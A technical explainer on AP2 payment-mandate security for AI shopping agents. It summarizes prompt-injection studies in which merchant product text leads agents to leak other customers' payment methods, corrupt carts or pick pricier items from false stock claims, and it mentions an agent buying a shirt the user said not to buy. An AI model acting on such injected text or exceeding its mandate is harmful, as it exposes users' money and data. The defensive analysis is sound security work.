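Some attacks need no tool call. Suppose the software refuses to pay account B, and the agent then writes to the bookkeeper: "The supplier has moved to account B. Please update the records." If she does, the next payment passes every check. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm done only through the agent's reply, and Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent text-only attacks either. They note that FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text, so an interface could show the label to the user. The bookkeeper would then see that the claim came from an outside email.

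### Signing the decision for a remote tool

The company doesn't need a signature between the check and the payment tool if both run in the same program, but it does if the tool runs somewhere else, such as at a bank, and an order to pay account A must pass through other software to get there. After approving the call, the checking program can sign the tool's name and exact arguments, along with the other fields any signed order needs.

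The signature lets the bank detect whether an order was changed after the checking program approved it. It also lets the bank refuse orders that skipped the check, as long as the bank accepts only signed orders and only the checking program, not the agent's runtime, can use the key.

The checking program should also sign a hash of the policy it applied. If the bank receives a signed order for account B, the company can then find out whether account B was on the approved list at the time, and who put it there.

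## Reviewing signed purchases in the Agent Payments Protocol

When a payment order leaves the company, everyone who handles it has to agree on what to sign and what to check. AP2, the Google protocol whose first version didn't require replay checks, sets these rules for shopping agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since released version 0.2. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, will continue standardizing it, according to AP2's home page.

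Google designed the protocol for purchases from merchants rather than for supplier invoices, so in this example the bookkeeper asks her agent to buy a label printer.

### Roles and mandates

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Job in the purchase | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds a printer, assembles the order and carries out the purchase | Yes, AP2 expects one |
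| Merchant | Sets the price and signs the offer | Yes |
| Credential provider | Supplies the payment details, as a digital wallet does | Yes |
| Merchant's payment processor | Charges the card | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the bookkeeper what she is about to sign and collects her consent | No |

One company can play several roles. Even in a role that uses a model, ordinary code has to carry out the checks.

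The protocol has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase of certain items and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each type has an open form, which sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed form, which covers one final purchase.

A hash ties the two types together. The merchant writes the items and prices into a checkout document and signs it. If C is the signed document, the closed Checkout Mandate contains C and

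h = SHA256(C),

and the closed Payment Mandate contains the same h. Suppose a thief copies a signed Payment Mandate for a 149-euro printer and submits it with a checkout for a 900-euro laptop. The laptop checkout has a different hash, so the verifier refuses it.

The hash also lets the card network link a payment to an order without seeing what the bookkeeper bought. Someone could still guess the order by hashing likely orders, so AP2 requires randomness in the merchant's signature or a random value in the document.

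Some papers still use the names from version 0.1. Its Intent Mandate recorded the conditions under which an agent could buy, and its Cart Mandate covered one specific cart. These correspond roughly to today's open mandates and closed Checkout Mandate.

### Who signs

If the bookkeeper is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
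3. The trusted surface displays them. The bookkeeper approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who compares the hash with the current checkout and has the processor charge the card.
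6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If she wants the agent to buy the printer later, she approves open mandates before she leaves. These contain the agent's public key and her limits, which might allow one printer, from either of two shops, for up to 200 euros. When the agent finds a printer, it signs the closed mandates with its private key and submits them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against her limits. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one it relies on, so nobody can pair it with an open mandate that has looser limits. If a limit leaves something unresolved, the merchant can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase herself.

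The "user's key" may not belong to the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, the user has a credential from an issuer that the verifier trusts, such as a bank, and the user's wallet signs. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user consents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which applies the mandates to a common standard for online checkouts, says that in the second arrangement the merchant trusts that the provider's signature "implies user consent". The example open mandate in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* names its signing key "agent-provider-key-1".

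A reviewer should therefore first find out whose key made the signature. If it was the provider's, the signature shows that the provider reported the bookkeeper's consent.

### What each key could authorize

Aviv and colleagues list what an attacker could do with control of the user, agent, merchant and payment-side keys. The table adds the provider's key and the limits that follow from the specification.

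| Key | What misuse could authorize | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| User's | Any purchase, or an open mandate with any limits | Checks outside AP2, such as the card's credit limit |
| Agent provider's, if it signs for users | The same, for any customer the provider signs for | The same outside checks |
| Agent's | Any purchase that fits an open mandate naming this key | The limits in that mandate |
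| Merchant's | False offers and receipts in the merchant's name | A payment still needs a Payment Mandate |
| Credential provider's or processor's | Forged payment tokens or receipts | Checks by the card network and the bank |

AP2 forbids the shopping agent from signing a second purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed. This rule has a weakness because it relies on the agent it is meant to restrain to enforce it. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Anyone who builds one of these services should make that check mandatory.

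### What the constraints can bound

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and that all models and agents "MUST be considered potential attackers". An agent deceived by prompt injection may therefore choose a bad product, but the signed limits, which AP2 calls constraints, are supposed to ensure that the worst outcomes "are strictly bounded".

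An open Checkout Mandate can list the acceptable merchants and items. If it allows one printer and lists two acceptable models, an order for both fails, and so does an order that adds a box of labels. To protect the bookkeeper's privacy, the agent reveals only the entries that a verifier needs, such as the one shop it is buying from. The check fails if no entry is visible, so hiding the whole list wouldn't help a dishonest agent.

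AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds constraints on the payee, payment method and amount, and a total budget for repeated purchases. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. Its example mandate, for one pair of shoes, lasts an hour.

A mandate for up to 200 euros at any merchant still lets a deceived agent spend the money at the attacker's shop. A mandate's constraints also can't restrict what the agent does before the mandate exists, such as asking the wallet which cards are available.

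### Attacks through product descriptions

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran a small first test on the older version of the protocol. They built a shopping agent with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, with ten trials under each condition. The agent never put an irrelevant product first when the product descriptions were honest, but it put the attacker's product first in all ten trials when one description contained a hidden instruction. In a separate test, a malicious user asked for other customers' stored data, and the agent disclosed some in two of ten trials. With so few trials, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

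*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* reports larger tests on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2.0. The user and the wallet are honest, and the attacker is a merchant who writes product descriptions. The researchers tried three attacks:

- Vault Whisper tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods, for instance "for compliance".
- Branded Whisper tells the agent to corrupt the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment.
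- Selection Whisper gives no instruction. It makes a false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued and the more expensive one replaces it.

| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% |
| Branded Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42.3–68.8% |
| Selection Whisper | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |

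Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the sample's documented default model, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the successor to that model. Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older model, so the table doesn't support a ranking of the three attacks.

The rates for the two instruction attacks come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. In the first round, Vault Whisper succeeded 32% of the time and Branded Whisper 14%. A real attacker can also revise a text that fails, so the last round is a fair test, but its rates don't show how often a first attempt would succeed.

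The study also had no human participants, although the sample is for purchases that a person confirms. The 56% therefore measures how often a corrupted cart reached a signature. Some buyers would have noticed an extra item on the confirmation screen.

The sample agent put no constraints in either mandate, and the tests in Google's software kit confirm that an empty list produces no violations. This is partly by design, because AP2 uses constraints mainly when the user is absent. A user who is present is supposed to catch the problem herself. A company that builds on this sample without adding limits therefore depends entirely on what the bookkeeper notices.

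### Results on other models

The researchers repeated Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. The table shows some of these models, along with one each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% | 56.1–76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 51.2–71.6% |
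| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 31.5–51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 15.8–33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0.2–6.5% |

Claude Opus 5 often asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available or suggested a third product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's initial attack success rate of zero was misleading, because the test had cut off its replies before they reached the product name and the scoring had counted those replies as refusals.

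False claims manipulated some models more often than instructions did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. The difference is plausible because developers train models to distrust instructions in web pages, and a statement about whether a product is in stock looks like ordinary shopping information.

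The researchers tested Vault Whisper on eight models, 20 times each, with a general shopping prompt. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% against GLM-5.2 to 100% against Mistral Large 3. It succeeded 95% and 85% of the time against two models with the same price, and its success rates against two of Google's own models differed by 90 percentage points. A merchant or bank can't control which model a customer's agent uses, so AP2 can't depend on the model to resist the attack.

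They also tried the false claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the most effective sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. A page without the sentence never had that effect. The filter apparently covered what users type but not the pages the assistant fetched, where a merchant's text would be.

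### What A-VIP checks

The researchers propose a defense called A-VIP, which treats the user's signed request as a permission and checks each step toward the payment against it. A-VIP doesn't depend on recognizing malicious text.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup tied to the login session | Fetching another customer's payment details | Misuse of the right customer's details |
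| Payee check | Payment to anyone except the merchant that displayed the product | A dishonest merchant that displayed it |
| Comparison with the displayed listing | Added items, changed prices and wrong totals | A bad choice among the displayed products |
| Mandate checks | Replays, overlong validity and a second cart under one approval | A new mandate for the wrong product |
| Spending prompt | Nothing by itself, since it asks the user | A prompt the user approves without reading |
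| Text scanner | Some suspicious instructions | Reworded instructions |

In the sample code, the agent looks up payment methods by sending an email address, which a malicious description can supply. With A-VIP, the agent sends only a session number instead, and the credential provider identifies the user from the login. The provider then returns a token that can be used once, for one cart and one merchant, before it expires. The token itself contains these limits, as a macaroon does.

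The researchers checked four properties of this design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. The user's identifier never appears in a message that the agent or merchant can read, only the named merchant can redeem the token, the cart must match, and each nonce works only once. The proof covers only the design, so a credential provider's code could still contain mistakes.

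To check the cart, A-VIP saves each product's identifier, price and currency when the shop displays it. If the shop displayed the printer at 149 euros, A-VIP rejects a cart that charges 169 euros for it, adds a 20-euro box of labels that the shop never displayed, or contains only the printer but totals 169 euros. A-VIP accepts shipping and tax as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the bookkeeper's request allowed them. The payee check and the mandate checks cover the remaining ways to corrupt a purchase. In the tests, these controls together rejected all seven kinds of corrupted cart and no legitimate ones. Rewording the description doesn't help an attacker, because the controls compare only numbers and identifiers.

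They do require an accurate saved listing. The researchers assume the shopping agent that saves it is honest, but AP2 treats shopping agents as potential attackers. The runtime should therefore save the merchant's listing without passing it through the model.

None of these comparisons detects Selection Whisper, because the cart contains a real product at its displayed price, just as it would if the bookkeeper had wanted the better printer. The controls accepted all 68 carts that the attack produced on two models.

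A-VIP asks for confirmation when the user has set no budget and the cart contains a more expensive product than the cheapest one that fits the request. It did so for all 68 carts. It also asked for confirmation on all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that set no budget, and on none of the 8 that set one.

The researchers' claim that a stated budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing coverage seems too optimistic. Under their rule, a merchant could steer an agent with a 200-euro budget from the 149-euro printer to one for 189 euros without the bookkeeper seeing a prompt. Even if she does see one, she may not read it, as people often didn't in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The prompt should name the cheaper printer and give the agent's reason for rejecting it, so that she can check whether the shop has really stopped selling it.

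The text scanner is the weakest part. In a stress test, it flagged 12% of legitimate texts. Rewording got 79% of Branded Whisper instructions and 17% of Vault Whisper instructions past it. The researchers treat it as a secondary control. A-VIP needs about 20 milliseconds of computing per purchase and no extra model calls.

### How far the results carry over

No shop or bank has to run Google's sample code unchanged, so the tests don't show that any live payment service would make the same mistakes. The results still matter to developers who start from that code. Google, which the paper calls only "the vendor", accepted the report on Vault Whisper as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. The steering result generalizes best to other systems. Besides the consumer assistant, the researchers tested two unrelated systems for building agents, where the false claim changed the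 choice in 30 of 30 trials and 29 of 30 trials. The choice never changed without the claim. None of these tests outside AP2 involved a signed payment.

An ordinary access check would stop Vault Whisper. The credential provider could refuse to show a customer's payment methods outside that customer's own session, regardless of what the model requests. AP2 already makes the provider responsible for verifying that an agent may use a payment credential, so the sample doesn't fully implement the provider's role. The severity of the leak is limited because it reveals a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not the full card number.

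The researchers agree that a correct access check prevents the leak. They argue that A-VIP builds the protection into the protocol, so no provider can forget it, and that its token also can't be used to pay for a different cart. Those are good reasons to adopt the token eventually, but a provider with this flaw should add the access check today.

Google's other sample agent, for purchases in the user's absence, does set constraints on the payee and the amount. The researchers applied those constraints to the results of attacks based on false claims:

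| Result of the attack | Purchases | What the constraints did |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another merchant | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the expected price rejected all of them |
| Unrequested item added at the same total | 597 | Both constraints accepted all of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous budget let them through |

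This supports AP2's claim that constraints can limit the damage. But the researchers applied the rules only to purchases that other agents had already made. They did not run the second sample agent under attack.

They also left out the list of acceptable items. A different printer or an extra box of labels listed as a separate item would violate such a list, but a merchant could still hide the labels by selling them with the printer under a single product code. The bookkeeper would also have to choose a printer before the agent started shopping, and she may be using the agent to find one.

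### Threats beyond the product page

A merchant's text is only one way to influence the contents of AP2's mandates. Aviv and colleagues analyzed version 0.2 of the protocol in five typical arrangements of agents and tools and found 48 threats, including stolen keys, swapped software, payment services that mix up their customers' data, and missing records.

They scored each threat by averaging a standard severity score with a score for how much it depends on features of agents, such as memory and tool use. They then multiplied the average by 0.97 because they had only demonstrations and no known attacks. Malicious text that reaches the agent before signing gets

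(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

Eight threats scored at least 7.0, which counts as high. The formula gives higher scores to attacks that exploit agents. Replaying a mandate has a standard severity of 8.9 but scores only 6.3 with a single agent because it depends less on how agents work. That lower score is not a good reason for a company to delay its replay checks.

Five demonstrations cover the eight high threats:

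| Demonstration | What has to be wrong first | What the attacker gains | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated limits | A model decides whether a mandate matches the request, and someone has loosened its instructions | A signed limit above what the user wanted | A fixed rule compares the limits with the request |
| Look-alike tool | Agents accept any tool with a similar name, and the credential provider doesn't check who is calling | Use of the credential provider's restricted functions | Tie each tool to one server and check the caller's role |
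| Shared token storage | A credential provider doesn't separate its merchants' data | Another merchant's customer's payment token | Store and check the owner of each token |
| Downgrade | The agent accepts an address with a "1" in place of an "l" | A session under version 0.1, without the newer replay protection | Require an exact match |
| False risk data | Verifiers trust unsigned risk information from the agent | A stolen card passes without an extra security check | Accept only signed risk data |

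In the first demonstration, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50. Under the merchant's terms, a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. A second model is supposed to flag deviations from the user's request, but an earlier update instructed it to accept those that seem justified. The user sees the higher limit described as headroom and approves it. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

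The user could have refused, but the screen presented the change as routine. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and clearly indicate when any merchant could receive the money. It should also refuse to sign a limit higher than the one the user gave.

An implementation can undercut the protocol, as the false risk data shows. AP2's *Payment Mandate* describes the data as signals that the trusted surface collects. Aviv and colleagues found that in Google's reference code, the shopping agent fills in the data and no verifier checks where the values came from. A fraudster who runs the agent can therefore falsely report that the cardholder has already passed a security check.

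The researchers built their own AP2 system because no complete public one existed at the time. Their demonstrations show that the attacks work if the listed weaknesses are present, but not how common those weaknesses are. Eight outside raters reproduced the severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings, which suggests that the scoring is consistent but can't confirm that the formula measures real risk.

### What the records can settle in a dispute

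If the bookkeeper complains about the printer, an investigator can combine both mandates and both receipts, check the signatures, recompute the hash of the merchant's checkout and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate. Under AP2, the result counts as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". Proving what was on her screen also requires a record of the display software, as with her payment approvals.

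| Question | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| Did the merchant change the price after signing the checkout? | They settle this, because the hash would no longer match |
| Did the payment belong to this order? | They settle this, because both mandates contain the same hash |
| Did the agent exceed its limits? | They settle this if the open mandate contained the limit |
| Did the bookkeeper approve the purchase? | They show it only as reliably as the key and the trusted surface allow |
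| Why did the agent choose the more expensive printer? | They don't say |
| Who has to bear the loss? | They provide evidence, but the law and the contracts decide |

The agent and the merchant initially have the Checkout Mandate, while the payment companies have the Payment Mandate. A bank that receives a complaint can see the amount and the hash, but it has to get the list of items from someone else. AP2 doesn't yet specify how to request that list, how long anyone must keep it or how to resolve the dispute.

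Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and released as open source in March 2026, also produces evidence of what a user authorized. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* classifies it as an audit tool, which helps resolve disputes after a purchase but doesn't block the purchase itself. AP2's mandates do both to some extent, because the merchant and the credential provider must check them before the purchase goes through.

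Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a simpler example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may each have accurate records, but none of them connects the charge to the task. AP2 would help if the user's own wallet signs mandates, because the user never approved a mandate for the shirt and the merchant must refuse an order without one. If the agent's provider signs for its users, a faulty or compromised provider could produce a valid mandate for the shirt. An investigator would then need the provider's record of the user's consent.

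A false claim about stock is harder to prove afterward. The signed checkout lists the printer that the bookkeeper bought, but not the cheaper one or the false claim that ruled it out. A-VIP's saved listing would add the other products' prices, though not necessarily their descriptions, and the merchant can edit the page the next day. The company's runtime should save every product page the agent reads, with a timestamp, and keep the copies for as long as the company can dispute the charge.
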